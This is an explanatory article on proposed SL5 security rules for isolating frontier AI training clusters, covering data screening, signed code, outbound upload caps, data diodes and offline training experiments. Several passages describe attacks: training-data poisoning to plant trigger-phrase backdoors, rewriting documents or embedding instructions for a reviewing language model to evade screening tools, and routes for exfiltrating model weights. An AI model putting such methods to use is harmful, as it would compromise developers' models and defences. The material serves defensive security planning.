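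An enclave may be allowed to span neighbouring buildings. The task force requires hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic that leaves a secure area, expressly including connections between buildings. Meta's plan to divide 100,000 GPUs among several buildings might be allowed if those buildings count as one facility. The task force has not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

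The SL5 Network can cover several sites. Traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Researchers could then work in a city while the chips stay at a remote data centre. That matters for recruitment. Thiergart, who leads the task force, said in her 2025 talk that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert.

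Any room with access to protected information on the SL5 Network, including one in a city office, must meet the construction rules for US intelligence facilities. It needs soundproofing and shielding against radio signals, and it may have windows only where safety codes require them. The task force also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment.

Staffing may be a greater burden. Two authorised people must be present in these rooms at all times, and anyone below the highest of five clearance levels needs a continuous escort from someone at that level. Taken literally, the escort rule also applies to researchers who never touch the weights, because their terminals must be in the same kind of room. A developer would have to give much of its research staff a clearance designed for custodians of the weights, or pay cleared colleagues to sit with them. Thiergart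 herself called US government clearance too slow for the AI industry. She also said that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

### How outside data gets in

All outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. This applies to training text, test questions, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. Automated tools check the data for material designed to harm a model or manipulate its behaviour. Data that passes can move inside. The tools quarantine anything suspicious or impossible to process, and people then decide whether to admit it. If there is too much to read, they may review a sample large enough to check how well the tools work.

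Pretraining could fit this system reasonably well, because developers can finish most of the screening before they start training on the expensive chips. If they want to add recent web pages late in a run, they would have to move those pages into the staging area early enough for screening to finish in time.

The SL5 Network has no outside connection, so developers could not use it for reinforcement learning that relies on the live web or on another company's model as a grader. They would need recorded websites and local copies of software packages, and human raters would have to work in a secure room unless staff carried the answers out to them.

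Screening is difficult because poisoned training data doesn't have to look harmful. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. To plant one, an attacker might publish many programming examples that pair an ordinary phrase with insecure code. Each example could pass for the work of a careless programmer, and a tool that checks one document at a time may miss the repeated pairing that makes them dangerous.

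The size of the corpus adds to the problem. If Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 15 billion documents. An attacker who poisoned one in a million would have planted 15,000. A tool that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would quarantine about 15 million. For ordinary web text, a developer could discard those and lose only 0.1 percent of the corpus. That would spare the reviewers, but it would not remove poisoned documents that the tool missed. Discarding also works poorly for code, because a training program may not run without a package that looks suspicious.

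Attackers can also target the screening tool. If they have a copy of it, or a similar tool, they can keep rewriting a document until it passes. They might also write a code comment containing instructions for a language model that reviews the code. The task force requires detection tools to resist such attacks, although it considers the problem unsolved.

Developers would have to record which version of a tool screened each piece of data, so that they could recheck the data when better tools appear. A later check might find poisoned data that a model has already trained on. Developers would then have to return to an earlier checkpoint, try to train away the resulting behaviour, or start again. Screening can therefore delay work and still fail to prevent sabotage.

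### Code and experiments

The task force bans interactive coding in the enclaves. Researchers often use notebooks, which let them type a few lines of code, see the result at once and decide what to try next. In an enclave, all code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs.

The chips would have to check these signatures themselves, down to the small programs that perform individual mathematical operations. Operations that are harmless alone might still leak data when an attacker runs them in a certain order. The task force proposes that chips accept only approved sequences, or that developers combine several operations into one program and verify it as a whole. Either method could make it harder to speed up a run while it is under way, because engineers often gain speed by rewriting these programs. The task force has not established that such checks are practical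 for training, fine-tuning or interpretability.

These rules are stricter than RAND's at SL3, where a researcher may run arbitrary code if a cap limits the output. The task force requires both a cap and signed code, partly because it wants to stop sabotage as well as theft. The cap affects only work that sends out a lot of data, while the signing rule affects every new program that accesses the weights, however little data it sends out. A developer worried mainly about theft could adopt only the cap and allow interactive coding inside. It would probably lose much less research time, but it would have weaker protection against code that damages the model.

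The SL5 Network allows rapid prototyping outside the enclaves, where code that has not been through full human review can run in confined environments with few privileges. The task force especially has in mind AI research by AI models, in which a protected model in the enclave writes an experiment that runs outside it. Lower-risk models can also stay outside the enclaves, so researchers could test a training method on a small model at close to their normal speed and submit the code for signing only when they want to use it on the protected model. Much of Hugging Face's work before the main SmolLM3 run consisted of such tests.

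Some problems, however, appear only at full scale, as Solar Open's slow data loading did. An engineer would have to investigate such a problem in the enclave, where each new diagnostic program needs approval.

In reinforcement learning for programming, the model writes thousands of programs that must run before it can receive a score, and nobody can review and sign each one. Those programs would presumably run in sandboxes on the SL5 Network, outside the enclave, so the model's code would have to cross the capped connection at every attempt. This kind of training would therefore depend much more on the size of the cap than pretraining does.

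Interpretability research stays in the enclave because it needs the model's weights and intermediate values. Researchers often choose their next question based on the last result. Under the draft rules, they would write an analysis, test it on a small model and have it signed before running it on the protected one. To avoid repeating this for every question, a developer could approve a general tool in advance. For example, the tool might take a text and a layer number and report which values in that layer are unusually large. A flexible tool gives an attacker more opportunities to extract weights, but the hardware cap would limit how much data the tool could send out.

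### Debugging a failing run

Consider an engineer on duty during a two-month run. The loss suddenly rises, and an automatic restart does not help. The task force does not describe such a case, but its rules determine most of what the engineer could do:

| Step | What happens under the draft rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery software restarts the run from the last checkpoint | The software is inside the enclave and already has a signature | Unchanged |
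| The engineer looks at the loss and gradient curves | The curves reach a secure office through the capped connection | Unchanged in the office, impossible from home |
| The engineer repeats the failing steps on other machines | An approved program does this inside the enclave | Unchanged |
| The engineer reads the suspicious training text | The SL5 Network holds a copy | Unchanged |
| The engineer looks up an error message online | The engineer leaves the secure room and uses a computer with no path to the protected network | Slower |
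| The engineer opens the checkpoint in a notebook | The task force bans interactive coding in the enclave | Impossible |
| The engineer examines the weights with a new program | The program needs testing and a signature | Slower |
| The chip supplier's specialist looks at the machine | The visitor needs a continuous escort | Slower |
| The engineer sends the checkpoint to an outside specialist | The network has no outside connection, and the cap blocks bulk transfers | Impossible over the network |
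| The engineer installs a corrected library | The library goes through the staging area, testing and signing | Slower |
| The engineer restarts the run with the corrected code | The restart takes its normal time once the code has a signature | Slower if the code is new |

Some steps that look unchanged could still take longer. The task force requires two people to approve certain privileged actions, and developers decide which ones. If a developer included every restart from an older checkpoint, the engineer would have to wait for a second person's approval each time. Staff would also have to work night shifts in the secure office, since nobody could respond from home.

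The draft requires an AI chip to prevent the server that contains it from reading sensitive data in the chip's memory, so debugging tools that normally copy values from the chip to the server would probably need redesigning. An approved program could instead run on the chip and return a small result, such as the largest value in each layer.

The total delay depends heavily on how many new programs the engineer needs. Suppose finding the fault takes five analyses, each requiring a new program that takes three hours to test and sign. The engineer waits 15 hours for work that might take less than an hour in a notebook. If 10,000 GPUs are idle during that time, the developer loses 150,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as Hugging Face used for all its SmolLM3 experiments and debugging. The loss would be much smaller if the run could continue from an older checkpoint while the engineer investigated.

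Preparation could remove many of these waits, though unfamiliar faults would still cause long delays. For example, a scan for extreme values like those in Meta's damaged model could be signed before the run starts. Developers could also keep code reviewers on duty day and night. The task force leaves much of the testing procedure to the developer, as long as it is suited to attacks by capable states, so the developer's choices would strongly affect the slowdown.

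### Questions the task force leaves open

The task force has not set figures for the outbound cap, which developers are meant to choose based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect. Until they do, nobody can say whether an activity the rules permit in principle would fit under the cap. The task force also lists training across several sites as a key open question. If frontier runs outgrow any single facility, the rule confining each enclave to one site would prohibit them unless developers used training methods that exchange far less data.

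The necessary chips may not be available in time either. Chip designers must include features such as memory isolation and signature checks before manufacturing, so developers can't add them to chips they already own. The task force also wants the enclaves to use shielded racks that cut the power of escaping electromagnetic signals by a factor of 10 billion, though it is still considering a weaker requirement.

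The encryption devices between sites must block all traffic when they fail, which protects the data but could cut off a remote office during an emergency. The task force has not decided what backup would prevent this. It also has not worked out how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, although Thiergart considers such staff impossible to replace in some critical positions.

According to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Trials in these prototypes could measure how long it takes to review code or investigate a deliberately planted fault, which would be better evidence than a written requirement.

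### Starting with inference

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, proposed in 2025 that the US government start with something easier than training. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends small pilot facilities that would support inference (running a finished model) but not pretraining. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would use the pilots to test equipment, train staff and solve design problems. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

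Inference is a sensible place to start because operators can bring in a finished model once and then run fairly stable software on far fewer chips than a large training run needs. The pilots would also serve government clients, a much smaller group than the users of a public chatbot. Public services are harder to isolate. RAND exempted models in production from its completely isolated network, and Thiergart asked in her talk whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

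A successful pilot would therefore show little about whether developers can train in isolation. It would test the building, the access rules and the protection of stored weights, but not the activities that account for most of the doubt about an isolated training cluster: delivering a training corpus, changing training code frequently and finding a fault among thousands of chips.

The order of construction also leaves models exposed during training. Nevo suggests that the pilots could serve as emergency shelters for models found after training to be critical to secure. By then, attackers may have had months to copy checkpoints from a less secure cluster. Moving the finished model could not undo an earlier theft, and it would prevent a later one only if the developer also deleted or secured every other copy.

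Nevo argues that preparing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because developers do not have to use them immediately. But a developer that discovered a dangerous capability halfway through pretraining could not move the run into a pilot built only for inference. It would have to stop the run, wait for a full-scale facility, or continue on the less secure cluster.

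## Which data flows fit under a limit on outbound traffic

The SL5 Task Force does not set a number for the outbound cap, but a developer can calculate one by dividing the size of its model by the time a theft should take. It can then compare that cap with the amount of data its engineers need from the cluster. Developers publish few of these figures, so several of the inputs have to be assumed.

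### Model size and total output

Ryan Greenblatt popularised the case for outbound limits in 2024 with *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Emails and source code are small enough to smuggle out of a network, but a frontier model's weights are so large that a limit on total uploads might stop even a thief who already controls every server that runs the model.

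Greenblatt considered the harder case of a data centre that serves customers, where every answer uses outbound capacity. A limit works there only if all the answers the model ever writes take up less space than its weights, or not much more. He expects the number of tokens a top model processes for customers to be within a factor of 100 of the number it trained on, because if it were far larger, the developer would probably do better to spend more on training a better model. Under the Chinchilla rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per weight. Most of the tokens a model processes are probably prompts, which do not have to leave the data centre, so the number of tokens going out could be roughly as large as the number of weights.

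Whether a model's text output takes up more space than its weights depends on how much the text is compressed. Greenblatt took a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of compressed weights, 100 times his assumed figure for GPT-4. If it wrote a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt called optimistic, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. Uncompressed, at 2 bytes per token, they would take up 1,600 terabytes, 16 times the size of the weights.

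Experiments so far have not reached 0.1 bits per token. A small test by Fabien Roger, published with Greenblatt's argument, got below 1 bit per token with weak models. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real conversations with language models. A small model predicted each token, so predictable tokens took up very little space. With versions of that model adapted to particular topics, the text shrank to about 9 percent of its original size, or roughly 1.4 bits per token. At that rate, the 8 billion books would take up 144 terabytes, almost one and a half times the size of the weights.

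Rinberg and colleagues saved far more space by having the large model send ten bits instead of its answer. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model inside replies to each with one bit. On easier tests, the small model then corrected 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and the large model had got right. On harder tests, it corrected 7 to 38 percent. Most of the gain on the easier tests came from the small model checking its own work. An operator could serve customers this way under a very strict cap, but customers would often get worse answers than the large model could give.

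Greenblatt estimated a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent any theft that did not breach the building's physical security, and a 60 percent chance that they would be useful even without such a guarantee. These estimates are rough, because he is not a security specialist and had not asked specialists to review the proposal.

Commenters on the proposal worried that a large number of users would make theft faster. If an attacker hid 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model in each conversation, stealing the model would take 500 months at 10 million conversations a month, but only five months at a billion. Greenblatt had argued that such an attack would be hard to hide, because it would have to alter much of the traffic for a long time and users would notice strange answers. Others pointed out that employees may download huge test results and server logs. The proposal's remedy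 is to put the staff's servers next to the data centre and limit uploads from those too.

A trend towards smaller models weakens the argument more seriously. A model a tenth of the size takes a tenth as long to steal at the same transfer rate, and its lower price encourages customers to use it more, which adds to the outbound traffic. Reasoning models partly offset this, since most of the text they generate before answering does not need to be sent to users.

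### Deriving a cap for a training cluster

A cluster used only for training has no customer traffic, which removes the largest and least predictable item from this comparison. Greenblatt suggested that a developer could train at a separate site with stricter upload limits and then physically carry the weights to the data centre that serves customers. The training site has to send out only what its staff need. Its owner can set the cap first and then see which activities fit:

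allowed outbound rate = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ time the theft must take

A model with 2 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 4 terabytes. For a theft to take at least a year, outbound traffic must be limited to about 11 gigabytes a day, or 1 megabit per second, which is much slower than an ordinary home connection.

Thieves can compress the weights, so the smallest useful copy may be smaller than the original. If they could shrink the weights eightfold (also an assumption), the copy would be 0.5 terabytes and the cap would have to fall to about 1.4 gigabytes a day. If the cap stayed at 11 gigabytes a day, they would have a complete copy in 46 days, before a two-month run had finished.

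The time a theft must take matters just as much. RAND's example for a capped server limits outbound traffic to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, so stealing them would take more than 100 years. For the 4-terabyte model, that allows at most 110 megabytes a day. A theft time of one year may be enough if newer models will have overtaken this one by then, or if the developer expects to discover an intruder within months. It is too short for a model that would still be dangerous in ten years. Smaller models also need a lower cap. With 100 billion weights and a one-year theft time, the cap would be about 0.5 gigabytes a day, even if the thief didn't compress the weights.

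The formula counts all of the capacity as available to the attacker, although legitimate traffic would use some of it. Developers can make theft harder by regularly reordering a model's neurons without changing its outputs. Pieces copied on different days would then not fit together without extra work. Greenblatt also recommends counting the outgoing data with several independent devices, preferably from different manufacturing processes, so that one hidden flaw cannot disable them all. The operator must also watch for information carried in the timing of messages, which a count of bytes would miss.

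Anthropic already limits outbound traffic, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). The paper studies whether bandwidth limits could show that a data centre is not training a model.

### Outbound flows compared with the two caps

These estimates are for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs training the 4-terabyte model. The estimates for hardware measurements and the checkpoint are scaled up from the published figures for Solar Open. Those for training curves, logs, samples, researchers' files and activations use assumed volumes, and the estimate for the server's memory assumes eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

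| Outbound flow | Estimated size | Use of the 11 GB daily cap | Use of the 1.4 GB daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.07 GB a day (1,000 values of 8 bytes every 10 seconds) | 1% | 5% |
| Hardware measurements every 30 seconds | 45 GB a day | 4 times the cap | 33 times the cap |
| Hourly averages of the same measurements | 0.4 GB a day | 3% | 28% |
| Text logs | 3.3 GB a day (1 MB per GPU, compressed to a third) | 30% | 2.4 times the cap |
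| Sampled outputs | 0.8 GB a day (100,000 samples of 2,000 tokens) | 7% | 58% |
| Files for 100 researchers | 5 GB a day (50 MB each) | 46% | 3.6 times the cap |
| Activations for one text of 1,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 30% of a day's allowance | 2.4 days' allowance |
| Memory of one server | 640 GB | 58 days' allowance | 15 months' allowance |
| Full checkpoint with optimizer state | 25.5 TB | 6.4 years' allowance | 51 years' allowance |
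| Daily synchronisation with another site | 4 TB a day | 365 times the cap | 2,920 times the cap |

Training curves, hourly averages, logs, samples and researchers' files all share one cap. Together they come to about 9.6 gigabytes a day, which fits under the 11-gigabyte cap but leaves little room for anything unusual. Under the 1.4-gigabyte cap, the operator would have to keep the logs inside and compress the samples. Rinberg and colleagues note that standard compression shrinks most text to about a third of its size. With both measures, each of the 100 researchers could take out about 6.5 megabytes a day, enough for many charts and pages of text but not for large data files.

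Hardware measurements come to only 2.3 gigabytes a day on the Solar Open cluster, but the amount grows with the number of chips, so a large cluster should store the full record inside and send out only averages and alarms. If engineers need the detail from a particular hour, a program inside the cluster can search for it.

A slow connection also delays individual files. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-megabyte file takes 13 minutes to leave even with no other traffic, and under the 1.4-gigabyte cap it takes an hour and three quarters. An operator could allow short bursts within a daily total, but would then need a device that reliably counts outgoing data, because the cable could carry more than the daily limit.

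**Memory and activations.** The memory of a training server contains part of the weights, so a developer would not want to export a full copy even if the cap allowed it. Engineers often need much less. Meta's tool for finding stuck machines stores less than 1 megabyte per GPU, or up to 10 gigabytes for this cluster. Exporting all of that data could nearly fill the 11-gigabyte cap, but if the tool runs inside the cluster, only the name of the faulty server has to leave.

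Activations are the intermediate values that interpretability researchers study. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,384 two-byte values per token, saving them all takes 3.3 megabytes per token. Even under the 11-gigabyte cap, researchers could export the activations for only three 1,000-token texts a day. If they export only the 100 largest values in each layer, using 4 bytes to store each value together with its position, each text takes 40 megabytes. Interpretability research can therefore continue under a cap if the calculations run inside the cluster, but researchers cannot download everything and decide later what to look at.

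Checkpoints that include the optimizer state are too large for any reasonable cap on outbound traffic. Solar Open's checkpoints took up nearly 13 bytes per weight because they included it, and the same ratio gives 25.5 terabytes for this model. A cap that let such a file through would also let a thief take the weights.

Synchronisation fails for the same reason. To exchange gradients, a site normally sends one number for every weight, which at 2 bytes each is as much data as the model itself. If the cap is set so that stealing the model would take 365 days, one exchange a day uses 365 times the permitted capacity, whatever the size of the model. Exchanging gradients less often lets sites use slower links, but it doesn't reduce traffic enough to fit under the cap. In a test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a model with 8 billion weights trained on two servers that exchanged updates every 500 steps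 instead of continuously. Traffic between them fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. That is still about nine days' allowance under the 11-gigabyte cap, and the model was 250 times smaller than the one in the table.

A limit on outbound traffic can be strict enough for one purpose but too loose for another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a connection that takes ten hours to transfer a model's gradients. That may be slow enough to discourage training across separate groups of chips, but a thief could also copy the model's weights in ten hours, so the cluster would not be secure.

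Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which couriers carry the gradients between sites once a day on encrypted drives. But gradients as large as the model would then leave the building every day, so the protection would depend on the encryption and the couriers instead of the limit on outbound traffic.

**Reinforcement learning.** Generated text can exceed the cap if the training environments are outside the boundary. According to measurements cited by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a GPU running a model with 671 billion weights produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second, or 864 million a day. If the operator compresses the tokens from 2 bytes each to 9 percent of that size, as in the experiments on chat text, the daily output of 70 such GPUs fills the 11-gigabyte cap. A large run would use far more GPUs. The operator could keep the reasoning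 text inside and send out only the code or commands that the environments need. If the code and commands made up a twentieth of the text, 1,400 GPUs could run before the cap was full.

This estimate assumes the fastest published generation speed, and a larger model would be slower. It also assumes the best compression, which requires the same small model on both sides of the boundary. Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny differences in how the two copies calculate can make the text impossible to decode. Moving the environments inside the boundary avoids this problem, which gives developers a strong reason to move code sandboxes there.

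### Delivering training data through a one-way link

Inbound transfers are easier. A 60-terabyte text corpus like Llama 3's takes about 13 hours to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. Bringing in 10 petabytes of video or unfiltered web data within 30 days would require a continuous rate of about 31 gigabits per second.

A one-way link has to cope without any reply from the receiver. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built such a link from about $70 worth of ordinary fibre-optic parts and tested programs for sending data through it. Their own program, pydiode, works as follows:

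1. The sender splits the data into numbered packets and collects them into groups, by default of 100.
2. It sends each group twice, so a group survives if up to 100 packets in a row disappear.
3. The receiver uses the numbers to put the packets in order and waits until a group is complete before saving it.
4. At the end, the sender transmits a hash of all the data. The receiver calculates its own hash and compares the two, which reveals any error that remains.

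Other programs use forward error correction. The sender calculates extra packets from the original ones. If some packets go missing, the receiver can reconstruct them from the rest. This takes less capacity than sending everything twice, but it fails if too many packets from the same block go missing.

In tests of a minimal program on Linux computers, 99.99 percent of the lost packets disappeared because the receiving program was too slow to collect them from the computer's memory, not because of the cable. These losses came in clusters, so the second copy of a packet should not immediately follow the first. Sending data more slowly does not always help, because some settings lost more data at lower speeds.

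The one-way transfer program lidi completed all 10,000 test transfers of 1 gigabit each when it added extra data equal to 50 percent of the original. With its default of 2 percent extra data, 0.71 percent of the transfers failed. The 50 percent setting took 1.61 seconds per transfer, so a link with a nominal speed of 1 gigabit per second delivered about 620 megabits of useful data per second. The program pydiode, sending everything twice, delivered about 425 megabits per second.

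If faster links lose the same share of their speed, a 10-gigabit link running lidi would take about 21 hours to transfer the 60-terabyte corpus instead of 13. The 10-petabyte delivery would need a nominal speed of about 50 gigabits per second with lidi and 73 with pydiode. These estimates are extrapolated from a slow link, and specialised hardware may do better or worse. Story and den Besten point out that commercial vendors do not publish reliability data.

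Ten thousand successful test transfers also do not guarantee that a much longer delivery will succeed, because they are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.03 percent. The 60-terabyte corpus is the size of 480,000 test transfers, so as many as 144 could fail. Hashes would identify the damaged files. If the cluster had a capped outbound connection, the operator could send back a list of them in a few kilobytes. Behind a complete air gap, a person would have to carry the list out, or the sender would have to repeat the whole delivery.

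Data diodes with the necessary speed are on sale. NATO's catalogue entry *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE 802* describes a 10-gigabit device that Denmark has certified for information up to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest classification. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* gives speeds from 100 megabits to 10 gigabits per second for the company's product. Owl Cyber Defense's *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) lists models for up to 10, 50 and 100 gigabits per second and names AI training data as one use. Patton, another manufacturer, advertises 100 gigabits, divided among four channels.

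These figures come from the manufacturers, not from independent measurements. But the text corpus needs only one 10-gigabit device, and even the 10-petabyte delivery needs only five to eight in parallel, so link speed is unlikely to prevent pretraining on an isolated cluster.

### How much incoming data people can review

Checking the data takes far more work than moving it. Software could do the first pass on a corpus of 10 billion documents, each 1,000 tokens long, in about six days. This assumes a screening model with 1 billion weights that needs two calculations per weight for every token, running on 100 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion calculations per second. A more capable model with 100 billion weights would need 10,000 GPUs to finish in the same time, so thorough screening could compete with research for chips.

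People cannot read everything that the software flags. If it flags 0.1 percent of the documents, reviewers have 10 million to read. At one minute each, that takes about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours. A team of 83 could finish in a year, but that is too slow for late additions to the corpus.

This result depends mostly on the flagging rate. At 0.001 percent, one person could finish in ten months, but a tool that flags so few documents may miss more of the dangerous ones. The estimate of one minute per document is also uncertain. A reader might dismiss an obvious false alarm in seconds, while a specialist could need an hour to find a weakness hidden in a program.

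A developer would therefore have to sample the flagged documents. One person can read 10,000 of them in about four weeks. If the reader finds no malicious documents, and would have recognised one, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.03 percent of the flagged documents, or 3,000 of the 10 million, are malicious.

Sampling works much less well on documents that the tool did not flag. If an attacker has poisoned one document in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of containing any. Reviewers can therefore measure how often the tool raises false alarms, but they cannot show that a corpus is free of rare poison. Adding reviewers would slow intake without changing this much, so the better automatic detection that the task force hopes for matters more than the size of the review team.

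### How long debugging delays might last

Engineers cannot work out from the cap how long they will wait for permission to run new code. A simple estimate of the time lost is the number of failures that need a person multiplied by the hours isolation adds to each.

Published interruption counts supply the number of failures, though no developer has published the added hours. Assume again that testing and signing one new program takes 3 hours, and that an engineer needs either one program or five in a row. Assume also that the whole cluster stands idle during the wait. The results, as a share of each run's length, are:

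| Run | Failures that may need a person | Loss at 3 hours each | Loss at 15 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 3 in 54 days | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Solar Open | 17 in 73 days | 3% | 15% |
| Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs | Up to 37 in about 74 days | 6% | 31% |
| OPT-175B | At least 35 in 2 months | 7% | 36% |

Meta did not state how long the job on 32,000 GPUs ran. The 74-day figure is an estimate based on the job's interruption rate, assuming eight GPUs per server.

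The highest figures are probably much too high. Most of OPT's manual restarts dealt with broken machines, and software now replaces those without new code. The 37 cases in Meta's newer job came from only seven servers, so if each server had needed just one investigation, the loss would have been between 1 and 6 percent. The figure for Llama 3 may be too low, because Meta counted only significant manual work.

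The loss depends most on the assumption that the cluster stands idle. A developer could reduce the loss by keeping enough spare machines to reproduce a fault separately while the main run goes on, unless continuing would produce a damaged model.

Urgent code changes add a little more lost time. ByteDance's one-month run had 31 code or data changes. If three of them had been too urgent to wait for the next scheduled restart, and each had needed 3 hours of review while the chips stood idle, the run would have lost 9 hours, or a little over 1 percent of its time. The cap on outbound traffic delays debugging only a little compared with these reviews, since even a 100-megabyte record of a failure takes 13 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second.

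## Experiments on training without the live internet or fast links between sites

Researchers have experimented with two activities that isolation would disrupt: reinforcement learning with live online services, and training one model at several sites. They studied offline search to make training cheaper and easier to repeat, and training across distant sites to combine chips connected only by slow links. None of the experiments tested isolation, but the results give some idea of what a model would lose in a cluster without the live web or fast outside connections.

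### What can replace a live service

In the search experiments, the model acts as an agent. It writes a query, reads the results, may open a page, and repeats these steps until it can answer. Training repeats each question several times, so the number of searches grows quickly. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page visits while training a model with only 4 billion weights. Commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for these searches and visits.

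Even if the security rules allowed these requests, they would use up outbound capacity. At 1 kilobyte each (an assumed size), 73.2 million requests come to 73 gigabytes, or almost a week's allowance under a cap of 11 gigabytes a day. A developer can avoid this by bringing a substitute inside:

- For a stored corpus, the developer downloads web pages once and runs its own search engine over them.
- A simulated search engine is a language model that writes plausible search results.
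- A self-hosted website is a private copy of a site such as a shop or forum. The agent can place orders or write posts, and the developer resets the site after each attempt.
- A package mirror is a local copy of a public software library. Programs that the model writes can install packages from it, but only those that the developer has copied.

Training on programming tasks needs the smallest change, because developers of coding agents already use isolated sandboxes, as Qu and colleagues point out. Web research is harder to reproduce offline because nobody can copy the whole web.

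### Building a copy of the web

A stored corpus must contain the pages that the training or test questions require. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built one for BrowseComp, a test with 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search the live web for supporting pages. It found no usable evidence for 124 questions. For another 137, the team could not download at least one of the pages, in some cases because the model had invented the address. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest, after which 830 questions remained, about two-thirds of the original test.

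The team added pages that looked relevant but did not help, to keep the right ones hard to find. The corpus has 100,195 documents and is about 3 gigabytes. Later collections are much larger. *CORE* (2026) describes tests on ClimbMix, a general web collection with 553 million documents and 400 billion tokens. At four characters per token, that is 1.6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could deliver in about 21 minutes. The size of such a collection therefore doesn't prevent isolation, though someone still has to screen the contents.

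The developer also has to run a good search engine. On the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions correctly with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1 percent with an engine that used a language model to compare meanings. GPT-4.1 improved from 14.6 to 35.4 percent. Both engines searched the same pages, so a weak search engine could lower an isolated developer's results more than the missing parts of the web would.

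### Training with simulated search

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, trained models to search without a search engine. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model answers questions with a real search engine, and the researchers save its queries and the documents it receives.
2. A model labels each document as useful if it contains enough information to answer the query, and as noisy if it does not.
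3. The researchers train a simulator on these examples, so that it can write either useful or noisy documents on request.
4. During reinforcement learning, the simulator answers the agent's queries. The share of noisy documents rises over time to make the task harder.

Only the first step needs the live web, and a developer could do it outside the protected cluster.

The researchers tested the finished agents on seven sets of factual questions, with Google as the search engine. An agent with 7 billion weights trained with the simulator answered an average of 40.9 percent correctly, while a comparable agent trained with a real search engine answered 39.5 percent. With 3 billion weights, the scores were 34.5 and 32.8 percent. The smaller model had scored 8.8 percent before reinforcement learning, so it could get almost all the benefit of reinforcement learning without live search during training.

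The small advantage of simulation probably came from the rising difficulty. When the researchers kept the share of noisy documents at one half throughout, the smaller agent scored 32.6 percent, about the same as with Google. The quality of the simulator also mattered, as the agent scored only 30.5 percent when the simulator had 3 billion weights instead of 14 billion.

However, the method only suits questions that the developer can already answer. The simulator's instructions contained both the question and the correct answer, so it could write a helpful document about a fact that it did not know. The method would not work for open-ended research, and invented documents can't teach an agent which real websites to trust. Simulation also takes chips away from training. The researchers used four GPUs for the simulator and four for the reinforcement learning.

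### Training on stored pages

In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between stored and live search. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. One searched a local copy of Wikipedia, and the other used live Google results. Everything else was the same, including a stored set of image-search results. After one pass through the training questions, the locally trained model averaged 48.8 percent on five tests, and the live-trained model averaged 1.9 points higher. Tool calls took less than 8 minutes in the local run and about 100 minutes in the live run.

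Some of the 1.9-point gap may be chance, because the researchers did only one training run of each kind, and a longer run might produce a different gap. But a second experiment suggests that agents need the live web more for answering questions than for learning how to search. The researchers took 246 questions for which the agent had run a text search, kept its queries unchanged and replaced Google's results with results from the local copy. Accuracy fell from 64.1 to 56.1 percent.

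The way the researchers calculated the reward may explain why training suffered less. Before training, the model tried each question eight times without tools. If it failed every time, they marked the question as one that required a search. A fifth of the reward depended on whether the agent correctly chose to search or to answer directly. The agent could earn this part even when Wikipedia did not contain the answer.

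Qu and colleagues built a much more varied environment with about 32 million pages from more than a million web domains. They generated questions from encyclopedia and news articles, deleted each source article from the corpus and added related pages from the live web. The agent then had to find the answer in other pages. All the reinforcement learning was offline, but the tests used the live web. On GAIA, a test of multi-step research and reasoning, the score rose from 55.6 percent before reinforcement learning to 71.3 percent after it.

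AgentCPM-Explore, another agent of the same size, trained on the live internet and scored 63.9 percent. Its developers reported that reinforcement learning had added only 3.8 points on GAIA and said the unstable web was a major source of error in the rewards. The comparison shows that an agent can learn offline and then work well online, but not that stored pages are better for training, because the two teams used different questions and training methods.

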